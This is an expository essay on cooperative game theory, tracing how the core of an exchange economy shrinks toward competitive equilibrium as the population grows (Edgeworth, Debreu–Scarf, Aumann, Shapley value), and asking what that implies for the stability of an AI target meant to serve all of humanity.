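# Core convergence in large economies and the stability of AI targets that serve all of humanity

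## The question and the ideas behind it

The core of an economy is the set of divisions of its goods that no group of people could improve on by withdrawing and trading among themselves. Economists have studied the idea since the late nineteenth century, mainly because the core shrinks towards the divisions that a competitive market would produce as the number of people grows. This result concerns things like bread, land and labour, but it may also bear on artificial intelligence, because a single AI might one day act on behalf of everybody alive, and people who want different things might not all be content with what it does.

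A *principal* is a person whose interests an AI should serve. A *humanity-wide target* is a specification of what an AI should pursue on behalf of all living people. Suppose an AI with such a target runs a large part of the world's production and research for about eight billion principals. Whatever the target is, some groups will get less from it than they think they could have. A rich country or an alliance of firms might do better by training its own AI and putting its own resources behind it, and if enough groups do that, the target is no longer humanity-wide. The question is which targets would give no group a reason to leave. If the result about large economies, which is a theorem about barter, carries over to AI, only targets that treat people as a market would can do this, and what people get from the AI would then depend on what they already own.

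### Coalitions, blocking and the core

The definitions are simplest in an exchange economy, where the goods exist in fixed amounts and the only question is who ends up with them. The economist Roberto Serrano sets them out in full in *Cooperative Games* (2007). Person *i* starts with an *endowment* $\omega_i$, the goods that this person owns before any trade or agreement and can still use if the agreement fails. An *allocation* specifies what each person receives. It is feasible if people receive no more in total than they brought.

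A *coalition* is any group of people who could act together, from one person to everybody. A coalition $S$ *blocks* an allocation $x$ if its members can find bundles $y_i$ for themselves, using only their own resources, so that

$$\sum_{i \in S} y_i = \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i$$

and every member prefers $y_i$ to $x_i$. The *core* is the set of feasible allocations that no coalition can block. Because a single person counts as a coalition, nobody in a core allocation does worse than they would by keeping their endowment. Because everybody together also counts as one, core allocations are (with ordinary preferences) *Pareto efficient*: no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The hard part is all the groups in between.

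A worked example in *The Core* has three players, Ren, Azel and Quinn, who can earn 1,000 by fighting a battle together. Ren and Azel could earn 900 without Quinn, Azel and Quinn could earn 600 without Ren, and Ren and Quinn could earn 400 without Azel. Anyone alone earns nothing. Suppose they agree on 350 for Ren, 450 for Azel and 200 for Quinn. This is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what that player adds to the groups he or she might join, and many people would call it fair. But Ren and Azel get 800 between them when they could earn 900 on their own, so they block it. They would block any division that gives Quinn more than 100, because that is all Quinn adds to what they can earn without Quinn. A split of 350, 550 and 100 is in the core, because no player or group could earn more by leaving. So is a split of 400, 600 and nothing for Quinn, which suggests that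 being in the core has little to do with fairness.

Sometimes the core is empty. In one of Serrano's examples, three people divide one unit of value by majority rule, so any two of them can take all of it. A division is in the core only if each pair receives at least 1. Adding the three pairs' shares counts each person twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. If the politics of choosing an AI's target worked like this, some majority would always be ready to replace the current target.

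Under standard assumptions, an exchange economy has a nonempty core, because it has a *competitive equilibrium*, whose allocation is always in the core. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and an allocation such that each person has the best bundle their endowment can buy, and supply equals demand. For example, suppose Anna owns 8 loaves and Ben owns 8 apples, and each of them scores a bundle by multiplying its loaves by its apples. If one loaf trades for one apple, Anna wants to trade 4 loaves for 4 apples and Ben wants to trade 4 apples for 4 loaves, so supply equals demand for both goods.

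Serrano points out that this concept depends on private ownership, since people can only spend what their endowment is worth. He also notes that it doesn't explain where prices come from. The core involves no prices, only groups and what they own. Economists found the convergence result so striking because it derives market prices from bargaining alone.

Gérard Debreu's Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode* (1983), places two theorems at the centre of welfare economics. The first is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The second is that, under suitable conditions, every Pareto-efficient allocation is an equilibrium at some prices. So almost any efficient allocation is a market allocation for some starting endowments. For example, an allocation that leaves Anna with 1 loaf and 1 apple and Ben with 7 of each is a market allocation if they start out that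 unequal. From here on, a *market-like outcome* therefore means an allocation that some competitive equilibrium would produce from the given endowments, whether or not anyone uses a market to reach it.

### From the contract curve to the modern core

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth asked how far self-interest alone determines the terms of a contract. He found that it doesn't settle them when only two people are trading. Anna and Ben both score zero without a trade, so either would accept 1 loaf and 1 apple rather than have no deal. Every efficient division between the extremes is stable, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over another. Edgeworth called the line of efficient divisions the *contract curve*. His own example was Robinson Crusoe bargaining with Friday over wages and work. He thought the typical result was deadlock, because every step along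 the curve that helps one party hurts the other.

Competition narrows the range, and Anna and Ben's numbers can illustrate Edgeworth's argument for this. Add a second Anna and a second Ben with the same goods and tastes, and suppose an arrangement leaves each Anna with 1 loaf and 1 apple and each Ben with 7 of each. One Ben can now offer both Annas a deal that excludes the other Ben. These three started with 16 loaves and 8 apples. If Ben takes 9 loaves and 6 apples, his score rises from 49 to 54. Each Anna gets 3.5 loaves and 1 apple, and her score rises from 1 to 3.5. The other Ben, "left out in the cold" as Edgeworth puts it, has to make a better offer, and the Bens as a group lose part of their advantage. Edgeworth called an arrangement a final settlement if it survives all such re-dealing. He argued that the range of final settlements keeps shrinking as the market approaches perfection.

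Debreu writes that this work had no successors until 1959, when Martin Shubik connected the contract curve with the core, a game theory concept that Debreu credits to Donald Gillies in 1953. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, disputes this and credits Shapley, in 1955. The general theorems followed, from Debreu and Herbert Scarf in 1963 and from Robert Aumann in 1964.

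Álvarez (2012), in *Price-takers vs. great numbers*, disputes that the modern theory is Edgeworth's. The paper reads Edgeworth as describing a series of two-person contracts, which people can enter without giving up all their other dealings. In the modern theory, a coalition that blocks stops trading with everyone else and lives on its own resources. The difference matters if people might leave a shared AI. A country that trains its own system could still trade with users of the shared one, and might even use the shared one for some purposes, so assuming a clean break is a modelling choice.

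Edgeworth also did not expect competition to settle everything. Trade unions interested him because he thought economists had wrongly told workers that unions couldn't benefit them. He argued that if the traders on both sides of a market form blocs of *n* people, the terms of trade become as undetermined as if there were only one *n*th as many traders. He expected this uncertainty to create a demand for arbitration, between nations and classes as well as in commerce. He proposed that the arbitrator follow utilitarianism and choose the arrangement with the greatest total utility, which lies on the contract curve. An AI acting for everyone looks much more like Edgeworth's arbitrator than like one of his traders.

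### The argument in five premises

Here is how one would get from the core to a conclusion about AI.

1. A humanity-wide target lasts only if no coalition would rather leave.
2. No coalition would rather leave exactly when the allocation that the target produces is in the core.
3. With very many people, the core contains only market-like outcomes.
4. So a lasting humanity-wide target must produce a market-like outcome.
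5. Market-like outcomes respect starting endowments, so redistribution away from them is unstable.

Only premise 3 is mathematical. Debreu and Scarf proved a version of it for economies made of many copies of a few types of people, and Aumann proved one for an idealised economy in which no individual affects the totals. Whether the world's population is close enough to either case is a factual question. Premise 4 follows from the first three.

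The idea that a target lasts only if nobody wants out is too strong, as it stands, as a claim about politics. People put up with arrangements they would rather leave, sometimes for centuries, because they can't organise or because someone would stop them. Serrano makes the much narrower claim that the core is a good prediction for settings where groups can form freely.

Premise 2 depends on substantive assumptions about what happens when a coalition leaves, although it looks like a definition. In the model, a departing coalition takes its whole endowment, loses nothing by leaving, and gets a payoff that doesn't depend on what everyone else does next. Serrano says explicitly that outsiders in the basic model cannot prevent a coalition from getting its payoffs, and that he is ignoring more general models. These assumptions are hard to believe for a group that leaves a shared AI to build a rival.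 The two systems might compete for the same chips or threaten each other. It isn't even clear what the group's endowment would be. For example, if the shared AI runs partly in data centres on a country's territory, it is unclear whether the country would keep them after leaving.

The last premise is part arithmetic and part fact. The arithmetic is that at equilibrium prices each person's bundle costs exactly what their endowment is worth, so a market-like outcome contains no net transfers. If premises 1 to 3 hold, then a target that transfers a significant amount from rich to poor will eventually face a coalition that can do better without it. But the theorem takes endowments as given, and in the real world laws, and the force behind them, determine what people can take with them when they leave an agreement. Changing those rules changes which allocations are market-like. So the argument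 might show that redistribution is unstable, or only that it has to happen through the rules of ownership.

The theorems also make an assumption that isn't in the list, which is that one person's consumption of a good leaves less for others. This is true of some things a target fixes, such as who gets the AI's labour. Other things, such as how much risk the AI takes with everyone's future, are the same for all principals. Economists call these public goods, and the theorems as they stand do not cover them.

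### What AI researchers have done with the core

The works that apply these ideas to AI claim far less than the five premises do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) contains the earliest claim related to premise 1, that the prospects of shared AI systems depend on how attractive they are compared with individual ones. Its examples include an office assistant for a whole team and a security system shared by several companies or nations. It proposes that people are more likely to share a system that is close to Pareto optimal, allowing for the principals' different beliefs. But Pareto optimality is a weaker requirement than the core. For example, the division that gave Quinn 200 was Pareto optimal because it wasted nothing, but Ren and Azel still had reason to leave.

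In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) mention that a badly served group might pool its resources and build its own system, but they say only that cooperative game theory "touches on these considerations."

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) makes the most direct use of blocking. It treats writing a joint statement as a sequence of choices about the next word or word fragment. A coalition of *r* people out of *n* controls a share *r/n* of the probability, and it blocks a policy for writing the statement if it can use that share to make all its members better off. In a toy experiment with three options at each of four steps, the policy that maximised the product of people's utilities (their *Nash welfare*) was in the core. The policy that maximised the sum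 of utilities, as Edgeworth wanted his arbitrator to do, was not in the core, and neither was a policy that chose at random. Endowments are equal by construction, so the result has no bearing on whether a stable target must respect unequal ones.

*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) divides payments among the creators whose work contributes to a piece of AI-generated content. It uses the least core, a relative of the core, rather than the Shapley value, so that no subset of creators is systematically underpaid. It doesn't address what the AI should pursue. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how training on human feedback combines conflicting judgements, covering topics from voting rules to the welfare lost when people report only which of two answers they prefer, but it doesn't use the core.

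## Why the core shrinks as an economy is copied

Premise 3, that with very many people the core contains only market-like outcomes, comes from a theorem Debreu and Scarf published in 1963. When Anna and Ben trade alone, the only possible coalitions are each person alone and the two together, which is why so many divisions are stable. Copying them creates coalitions of intermediate size, as when one Ben made a deal with both Annas, and each further copy adds more.

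In *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, Shapley and Shubik (1963) illustrate the power of middle-sized groups with three players who can earn 3 units together. If a pair can earn nothing on its own, every division of the 3 units is in the core. If a pair can earn 1, no player can get more than 2 in the core. If a pair can earn 2, the core contains only the equal division, and if a pair can earn all 3, the core is empty, as it was under majority rule. Copying an exchange economy also strengthens middle-sized groups, but it never empties the core.

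### Copies of people

Each person in a small economy has their own endowment and preferences, and is called a *type*. The *n*-fold *replica economy* has *n* people of every type, all with the original's endowment and preferences. The idea is Edgeworth's, as Barman and Echenique (2019) note in *The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies*. He asked his readers to imagine a new trader with "the same requirements, the same nature as the old X". Copying doesn't change market prices, because if supply equals demand at some prices, it still does when there are ten times as many buyers and sellers.

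Debreu and Scarf make four main assumptions:

- Preferences are strictly *convex*: someone who likes two different bundles equally would rather have a mixture of them than either one.
- Preferences are *continuous*: someone who prefers one bundle to another still does after a small enough change to either.
- People are *insatiable*, so they always want more.
- Everyone starts with a positive amount of every good.

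In an economy with two types, each A owns one unit of good *x*, each B owns one unit of good *y*, and everyone's utility is $\sqrt{xy}$. This is Anna and Ben's trade with their 8 loaves and 8 apples rescaled to one unit each. Utility is now the square root of their old score, which ranks bundles in the same order. This economy breaks the fourth assumption because the As own no *y*, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but we can find the whole core by hand.

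Because of the square root in the utility function, the utilities of a group that owns $X$ units of *x* and $Y$ units of *y* add up to at most $\sqrt{XY}$, however the members share the goods. They reach that total whenever every member holds the goods in the proportion $X$ to $Y$. The group can therefore divide $\sqrt{XY}$ of utility as it likes, much as Ren, Azel and Quinn could divide their 1,000. A coalition of *k* As and *m* Bs has $\sqrt{km}$ to divide.

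### Why no coalition can block a market outcome

In the example, the market price is one *x* for one *y*. Each person's endowment buys half a unit of each good, which gives a utility of ½. A coalition of *k* As and *m* Bs gets a total utility of $(k+m)/2$ from the market, but at most $\sqrt{km}$ on its own. The geometric mean of two numbers is never greater than their arithmetic mean, so no coalition can gain by leaving the market, however many people there are.

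The general proof, which Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, sets out, is just as short. Let $p$ be the equilibrium prices. Any bundle that a person prefers to their equilibrium bundle must cost more than their endowment is worth, because otherwise they would have bought it. Now suppose a coalition $S$ could give each member $i$ a preferred bundle $y_i$. Adding up the costs gives

$$p \cdot \sum_{i \in S} y_i > p \cdot \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i.$$

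But the coalition's members made the new bundles out of their own endowments, so the bundles and the endowments contain the same goods in total and must cost the same, which is a contradiction. This argument uses neither convexity nor large numbers. Large numbers matter for the converse, that only market outcomes remain in the core.

### Why identical people get identical bundles

The converse is hard even to state. *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) explains that each new trader adds dimensions to the space of allocations, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the core of a growing economy to approach anything. Debreu and Scarf get around this by proving that in the core of a replica economy, everyone of the same type receives the same bundle. A core allocation can then be described by one bundle per type, however many people there are.

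To see why, suppose an allocation gives different bundles to people of the same type. Take the worst-off person of each type and form a coalition of these people, one per type. Give each of them the average of what their type receives:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{i,j}.$$

The coalition can give each member the average bundle of their type using only its own goods. The whole economy has *n* endowments of each type, so dividing everything by *n* leaves one endowment of each type, which is what the coalition owns. Where members of a type had different bundles, the worst-off one prefers this average to what they had, by convexity. The other coalition members lose nothing, and whoever gained can give them a little of the gain, so every member ends up strictly better off and the coalition blocks the allocation.

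In the example, the coalition is one A and one B, who can get a total utility of 1 by themselves. So in the core, any A's utility plus any B's utility must be at least 1. All $2n$ people together can reach only $\sqrt{n \cdot n} = n$, which is 1 per pair, so every pair gets exactly 1. All As must therefore have the same utility *a*, and all Bs must have $1-a$. To reach the total of *n*, everyone must also hold equal amounts of the two goods, so each A has *a* units of both.

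Barman and Echenique note that the proof needs only coalitions with as many members as there are types. If an AI's target favoured some people over others of the same type, who own and want exactly the same things, quite small groups could therefore do better without it. Equal treatment applies only within a type, so a target that gave every A 0.9 and every B 0.1 would satisfy it.

### How narrow the core gets

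The core of the example is now a range of values of *a*. A coalition of *k* As and *m* Bs blocks *a* if

$$\sqrt{km} > ka + m(1-a).$$

Suppose the As are doing badly, so that the coalition has more As than Bs. Solving for *a* gives

$$a < \frac{\sqrt{km} - m}{k - m} = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{k/m}}.$$

Only the ratio $k/m$ matters, and the closer it is to 1 from above, the more values of *a* the coalition can block. With *n* people of each type, the smallest ratio above 1 is $n/(n-1)$. The binding coalition is therefore all *n* As with $n-1$ of the Bs. Swapping the types gives the upper limit, so *a* is in the core exactly when

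$$\sqrt{n(n-1)} - (n-1) \;\le\; a \;\le\; n - \sqrt{n(n-1)}.$$

| People of each type (*n*) | Lowest *a* | Highest *a* | Width | 1/(4*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.172 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.0263 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.4987 | 0.5013 | 0.00251 | 0.0025 |

The width is exactly $(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{n-1})^2$, which is approximately $1/(4n)$ when *n* is large. With eight billion people, half of them As, *n* would be four billion and the width would be about $6 \times 10^{-11}$.

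The binding coalition leaves out one B, who put one unit of *y* into the economy and took out $1-a$ units of each good. Without that person, the others have $1-a$ more of *x* and *a* less of *y*. If *a* is below ½, they gain more *x* than they lose *y*, and at one-for-one prices the gain is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} - a$ in utility. But they now own more *x* than *y*, and an unequal mixture is worth less, by $(2n-1)/2 - \sqrt{n(n-1)}$, or about $1/(8n)$. This loss falls as *n* grows because more people share the same one-unit imbalance.

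With ten of each type, the loss is about 0.013. If *a* is 0.48, the gain is 0.02, so the coalition leaves. If *a* is 0.49, the gain is only 0.01, so it stays. Since the loss is about $1/(8n)$, *a* can be below or above ½ by about that much, which makes the core's width about $1/(4n)$.

Nobody in the core can get more than they add to what everyone else could earn, which is the same limit that capped Quinn at 100. When there is one A and one B, the B adds the whole 1. With two of each, a B adds 0.586, and in a huge economy a B adds ½, which is the market share. A B can demand more than ½ only when the As would struggle to replace that B.

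Shapley and Shubik were struck that two such different models agree. People in a competitive market take prices as given and never form coalitions, while in the core they can collude in any way they like, and the threat of collusion keeps the outcome stable. Shapley and Shubik conclude that the market outcome has a special role "purely on the grounds of social stability", an idea that the argument about AI borrows.

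### Where the prices come from

The example has only two goods and two types, and its market outcome is easy to recognise. Debreu and Scarf prove the converse for any number of goods and types by constructing the prices.

Suppose an allocation stays in the core however many times the economy is copied. For each type, the welcome trades are the *net trades* (so much of some goods handed over, so much of others received) that would take a person from their endowment to something better than the allocation gives them. If the welcome trades of different types, in some proportions, cancelled out, so that people in the group received exactly what others in it handed over, a group with the types in those proportions could carry out the trades on its own and block the allocation. A small economy may not have enough people to form such a group, but a large enough replica does. Since the allocation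 is in the core of every replica, no combination of welcome trades cancels out.

When *a* is 0.45, each A would gain by giving up 0.478 of *x* for 0.391 of *y*, which would leave them with a utility of 0.452. Each B would gain by giving up 0.522 of *y* for 0.637 of *x*, which would raise their utility from 0.55 to 0.552. Four As and three Bs can make these trades with one another, exchanging about 1.91 units of *x* for 1.57 units of *y*. With three people of each type, 0.45 is just inside the core, whose lower limit is 0.4495. With four of each, there are enough As for the trade, so 0.45 is outside the core.

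Each net trade can be drawn as a point, with zero as the point for no trade. The weighted averages of welcome trades fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and zero is outside it. A flat surface (a line if there are two goods) can therefore be drawn through zero with the whole region on one side. The slope of this surface gives the rate of exchange between the goods, and so their prices. Since every welcome trade is on the same side, it brings in goods worth at least as much at these prices as those handed over. Nobody can therefore afford anything better than what they have, except possibly through trades that break exactly even, which take one more step to rule out.

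In symbols, following Border's version, let $\bar{x}$ be the allocation, let $\succ_i$ mean "is preferred by type *i* to", and let

$$P_i = \{ z : \omega_i + z \succ_i \bar{x}_i \}$$

be the welcome trades of type *i*. Let $P$ be the set of all weighted averages of points in these sets. The claim is that zero isn't in $P$.

Suppose it were. By continuity, trades close to a welcome trade are also welcome, so $P$ would also contain a point that is slightly negative in every good. Continuity also lets the weights be fractions with a common denominator *n*. So there would be welcome trades $z_i$ and whole numbers $k_i$ adding up to *n* such that

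$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{n} z_i = v,$$

with $v$ negative in every good. Form a coalition with $k_i$ people of each type *i*, and give each of them $\omega_i + z_i - v$. They already preferred $\omega_i + z_i$ to $\bar{x}_i$, and subtracting a negative $v$ gives them more of everything. Their bundles add up to

$$\sum_i k_i (\omega_i + z_i - v) = \sum_i k_i \omega_i + nv - nv = \sum_i k_i \omega_i,$$

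which is exactly what the coalition owns. So it blocks $\bar{x}$ in the *n*-fold replica, which contradicts the assumption that $\bar{x}$ survives every replication.

Zero is therefore outside $P$, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there are prices $p$, not all zero, with $p \cdot z \ge 0$ for every $z$ in $P$. Any bundle that type *i* prefers to $\bar{x}_i$ then costs at least $p \cdot \omega_i$. Because people are insatiable, some preferred bundles are arbitrarily close to $\bar{x}_i$, so $\bar{x}_i$ also costs at least $p \cdot \omega_i$. But the bundles together contain the same goods as the endowments together, so no bundle can cost more than its endowment, and $p \cdot \bar{x}_i = p \cdot \omega_i$ for every type.

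Border's proof stops here and shows only that preferred bundles cost at least as much as the endowment, but a competitive equilibrium requires them to cost strictly more. *Convergence of the core of a large economy* (Starr, 2010) completes the step by assuming positive endowments, which guarantee that everyone has some income. If a preferred bundle cost exactly what the endowment is worth, the person could take slightly less of everything and still prefer the smaller bundle, which would cost less than the endowment, and the previous paragraph ruled that out. In the two-type example, this step works even though the As have no *y*, because each A owns something valuable at the market price.

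Urai and Murakami (2015) state in *Replica Core Equivalence Theorem* that an allocation is competitive if and only if its copies are in the core of every replica.

### How fast the core shrinks in general

The width of $1/(4n)$ might be specific to the square root. Shapley and Shubik had another example in 1969 in which the core shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but in 1975 Shapley constructed economies in which it shrinks as slowly as one likes. He conjectured that these were rare. Debreu (1975), in *The rate of convergence of the core of an economy*, proved that for any number of goods and types, if preferences are smooth enough, the core shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$ except for a set of endowments with measure zero. Endowments drawn at random would almost certainly fall outside that set. Cheng (1981), in *What is the Normal Rate of Convergence of the Core?*, also found that the distance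 between core and competitive allocations falls in inverse proportion to the number of people, under somewhat technical conditions.

An economy that satisfies all of Debreu and Scarf's assumptions behaves in the same way. *Exercise 5.32* (Caley, 2004) works through a textbook exercise in which one type owns 8 units of one good and 2 of the other, and the other type owns the reverse. The market outcome is 5 of each good for everyone. If preferences are those of the two-type example, the first type can end up with anything from 4 to 6 of each good when there is one person of each type, 4.70 to 5.30 when there are two, and 4.95 to 5.05 when there are ten. The coalition that sets the limits is again everybody except one person.

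Taken literally, the theorem leaves a humanity-wide target almost no freedom. In the two-type economy with eight billion people, a target that moved *a* away from ½ by more than about three parts in a hundred billion would give some coalition a reason to leave. The gain from leaving would be tiny, however, so even a small cost of leaving could outweigh it.

That coalition would be everybody on Earth except one person, which is hard to take seriously as a political threat. But much smaller coalitions are enough to get close to the market outcome. 14 As can block 0.49 by leaving with 13 Bs, however many people there are in total. Blocking 0.499 takes 251 people. Barman and Echenique prove a general result for utility functions with more curvature than $\sqrt{xy}$. If no coalition of up to κ people can block an allocation, then there are prices at which everyone's bundle costs what their endowment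 is worth, to within an error ε, and anything they like better costs at least about as much as their endowment. κ has to be of the order of $h^2 \ell / \varepsilon^2$, where $h$ is the number of types and $\ell$ the number of goods, but it doesn't depend on the size of the population.

### Satiation, and too many types

Insatiability is the preference assumption that matters most for the conclusion. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 1979 example that has no competitive equilibrium. Three people start with equal shares of one unit of good A and two units of good B, and each must end up with exactly one unit in total. Two of them value A at 2 and B at 1, and the third values only B. If A costs more than B, the first two can afford only a third of a unit of A each, so a third of it goes unsold, while the third person has money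 left over and nothing to spend it on. If A costs no more than B, the first two each want a whole unit of A, and there is only one.

Braverman and colleagues handle satiation by redistributing the income that satisfied people leave unspent, and by pricing goods in several currencies, each infinitely more valuable than the next. These equilibria always exist in markets where each person receives one item or a lottery over items. As the economy grows, a stricter version of the core shrinks to exactly these equilibria. In this version, some members of a coalition can contribute what the allocation gives them instead of their endowments. So this core still converges when some people are satiated, but the outcomes it converges to can include transfers. If an AI made some people so rich that they wanted nothing more, these equilibria could redistribute their unspent income.

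The number of types is a bigger problem. Aumann points out that Debreu and Scarf's model applies only if the number of people of each type is very large compared with the number of types, which he considers "far from economic reality". If ε is 0.01 and we ignore the number of goods and the constants, κ in Barman and Echenique's bound is about 10,000 times the square of the number of types. Their theorem also requires at least κ copies of each type, so it would cover eight billion people only if they fell into about 90 types or fewer. Convergence might well happen with many more types than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. No two people own and want exactly the same things, so a strict count would give about as many types as people. With only one person of each type, the economy isn't copied at all and the theorem doesn't apply. Aumann's own model avoids types by treating the traders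 as a continuum.

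## Aumann's continuum of traders, and where the equivalence fails

For Aumann, a market is perfectly competitive when no single participant has any influence on it. With finitely many participants, each has a little influence, so he assumed infinitely many and represented each as a point on the line from 0 to 1. He admits that this may sound outlandish, but physicists also treat water as continuous, although it consists of a finite number of molecules.

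### The model and the theorem

Trader *t* starts with the bundle $\omega(t)$ and ends up with $x(t)$. Integrals take the place of sums, so an allocation is feasible if

$$\int_0^1 x(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 \omega(t)\,dt.$$

No individual matters, in the exact sense that changing one person's bundle changes the allocation function at a single point, which leaves its integral unchanged.

The size of a coalition is the length of line that its members occupy, or in other words its share of the population. The traders between 0.25 and 0.5 make up a quarter of the economy. Any finite group has size zero, and Aumann ignores such groups. A coalition $S$ of positive size blocks $x$ if there are bundles $y(t)$ that every member prefers to $x(t)$, with

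$$\int_S y(t)\,dt = \int_S \omega(t)\,dt.$$

Aumann proves that the core of this economy is exactly the set of competitive equilibrium allocations. He assumes that every good exists in some amount, that everyone always wants more of every good, and that preferences are continuous. A fourth, technical assumption excludes only groups so irregular that they have no well-defined size.

The main gain over replication is that the theorem doesn't involve types, so every trader can have a different endowment and different preferences. The proof constructs prices in the same way as Debreu and Scarf's, but with large groups of fairly similar traders in place of identical copies. Traders don't need to own some of every good, and they may prefer one bundle to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third.

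Preferences don't have to be convex either. Someone might be happy to live by the sea or in the mountains but hate dividing the year between them. This would be a problem for the replication proof, which gives people averages of bundles. In a continuum, a coalition can instead send half of a group of similar people to the sea and the other half to the mountains, which takes the same total resources. The HET Website's *Aumann's Core Equivalence Theorem*, part of an online history of economic thought, compares this to adding up circles that each have a small dent in a different place, so that the dents matter less as the number of circles grows.

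The equality is also exact. In the two-type economy with *n* people of each type, the core had a width of about $1/(4n)$, whereas with a continuum of traders it is a single point. But the equality would also hold if both sets were empty, and Aumann needs complete and transitive preferences to prove that an equilibrium exists.

Greinecker and Podczeck (2026), in *The Core in a Distributional Economy*, prove the theorem without listing any traders. They use only the distribution of characteristics, meaning the share of the population that has each combination of preferences and endowments. Several economists had written that this was impossible, because blocking seems to involve particular people. If the theorem applies to a humanity-wide target, the target's stability depends on what it gives people with each combination of preferences and endowments, and on how many such people there are,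 but not on who they are.

In 1974 the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the continuum a "fanciful extension," as quoted in the HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*. But a year earlier Donald Brown and Abraham Robinson had shown that the theorem is approximately true when the number of people is large but finite, so the assumption of infinitely many people isn't the weak point.

### Coalitions of any size

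Three papers in 1972 examined how large a blocking coalition has to be. Schmeidler (1972), in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, proved that if small coalitions can't block an allocation, no coalition can. Suppose 40% of the population could do better by trading only among themselves. So could an arbitrarily small sample of that group with the same mix of preferences, endowments and planned trades, because the sample's trades would also balance.

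Birgit Grodal added that, with *ℓ* goods, the coalition can consist of at most *ℓ* + 1 tiny clusters, each of people with similar preferences and endowments. Karl Vind proved that if one coalition can block an allocation, there is a blocking coalition of every size short of the whole population.

It is less obvious that large blocking coalitions exist than that small ones do. We can divide the population into a representative 99% and a representative 1%. The 99% can keep the existing allocation on their own, because their endowments add up to what it gives them. Members of the original blocking group within the 1% join them and make their own deal, and the coalition leaves out the rest of the 1%. The dealmakers can then spread a little of their gain over the whole coalition, so that every member is better off.

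The two-type economy shows what this means for eight billion people. Suppose half are As and half are Bs, and a target gives each A a utility of 0.45 and each B 0.55, although the market would give everyone 0.5. All of these coalitions would gain by leaving:

| Coalition | Share of the population | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|
| 6 As and 5 Bs | 11 people | 0.0025 |
| All the As and five-sixths of the Bs | 92% | 0.0025 |
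| All the As and 98% of the Bs | 99% | 0.0005 |
| Everyone except one B | Almost 100% | 0.000000000006 |

The target gives the Bs too much, so a coalition of nearly everyone can gain by expelling some of them. The remaining Bs can still trade with the As, and even they end up slightly better off. But the closer the coalition comes to including everyone, the less each member gains.

These results concern whether a blocking coalition exists, while *On blocking coalitions* (Greenberg, Weber and Yamazaki, 2004) counts how many there are. In a large finite economy, if an efficient allocation isn't close to a competitive one, almost exactly half of the coalitions whose share of the population lies in some range, say between 1% and 2%, can block it. The fraction that can block it can't be much more than half, because if a group and everybody outside it could both do better alone, the allocation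 wouldn't be efficient.

In the example, a group gains by leaving if it contains more As than Bs, but fewer than 1.49 As per B. A random group of a hundred people meets this condition 43% of the time, and a random group of a thousand meets it 49% of the time. In general, a group can block if it puts in more than it takes out, valued at the prices that go with the allocation, and if the mix of goods it owns isn't too far from what its members want. A large random group owns nearly the same mix as the whole population, so whether it can block depends on whether it is a net contributor, and the chance of that is close to one half.

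This theorem also addresses much of the worry about types, because it allows everyone to be different. It assumes smooth, convex preferences and a limit on how much anyone owns. For its conclusion to hold, the typical transfer has to exceed some constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, and for eight billion people $\sqrt{n}$ is about 89,000. So if the constant isn't huge, even fairly small departures from the market would give about half of all possible groups a reason to leave.

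It is therefore easy in principle to find a group that would gain, but harder for its members to find each other and learn what the others own and want. According to the HET Website, Andreu Mas-Colell suggested that a few well-informed people, whom he thought of as arbitrageurs, could do this while everyone else stays passive. An AI that knows its users' preferences well would make a very good arbitrageur, and it could work for a breakaway group as easily as for the shared target.

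### Sharing by marginal contribution

When Ren, Azel and Quinn divided their earnings, the Shapley value gave Quinn more than the core allowed. But Aumann (1975), in *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, proved that in a continuum the Shapley value gives the same allocations as competitive equilibrium. So a target cannot use the Shapley value to escape market outcomes in such an economy, even though the value rests on an idea of fairness rather than on threats to leave.

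The Shapley value approaches the market payoff in a version of the example with twice as many As as Bs. In the market, each B gets 0.707 and each A gets 0.354, because Bs are scarce. With two As and one B, the Shapley value gives the B 0.805, the average of what it adds when it joins nobody (0), one A (1) and two As (1.414). With four As and two Bs, each B gets 0.777, and this falls towards 0.707 as the numbers grow.

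The Shapley value averages what a person adds to every group they might join. In a huge population, almost all of these groups are nearly perfect samples of the whole, so a person adds about the same amount to each, and this amount is what their endowment is worth at market prices.

*Large Games Fair and Stable Outcomes* contains a finite version. If a game is large enough and each player has enough near-equals, no coalition can improve on the Shapley value by more than a small amount per member. In exchange economies with money, the Shapley value is also close to a competitive outcome.

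So a designer who chose the Shapley value because it seemed fair would end up with the market's distribution. Someone who owned nothing would get nothing, because they would add nothing to any group. The equivalence depends on measuring contributions by what people own, as the core does, so a rule that ignored endowments could give a different result.

### One large trader, or several

Aumann's theorem requires that no trader is large. He wrote that his results don't apply where individual traders aren't anonymous ("think of General Motors"), and for such markets he suggested a mixed model in which some traders are points on the line and others, called *atoms*, have positive size. If a few laboratories or states held most of the world's computing power, they would be atoms in any agreement about a shared AI.

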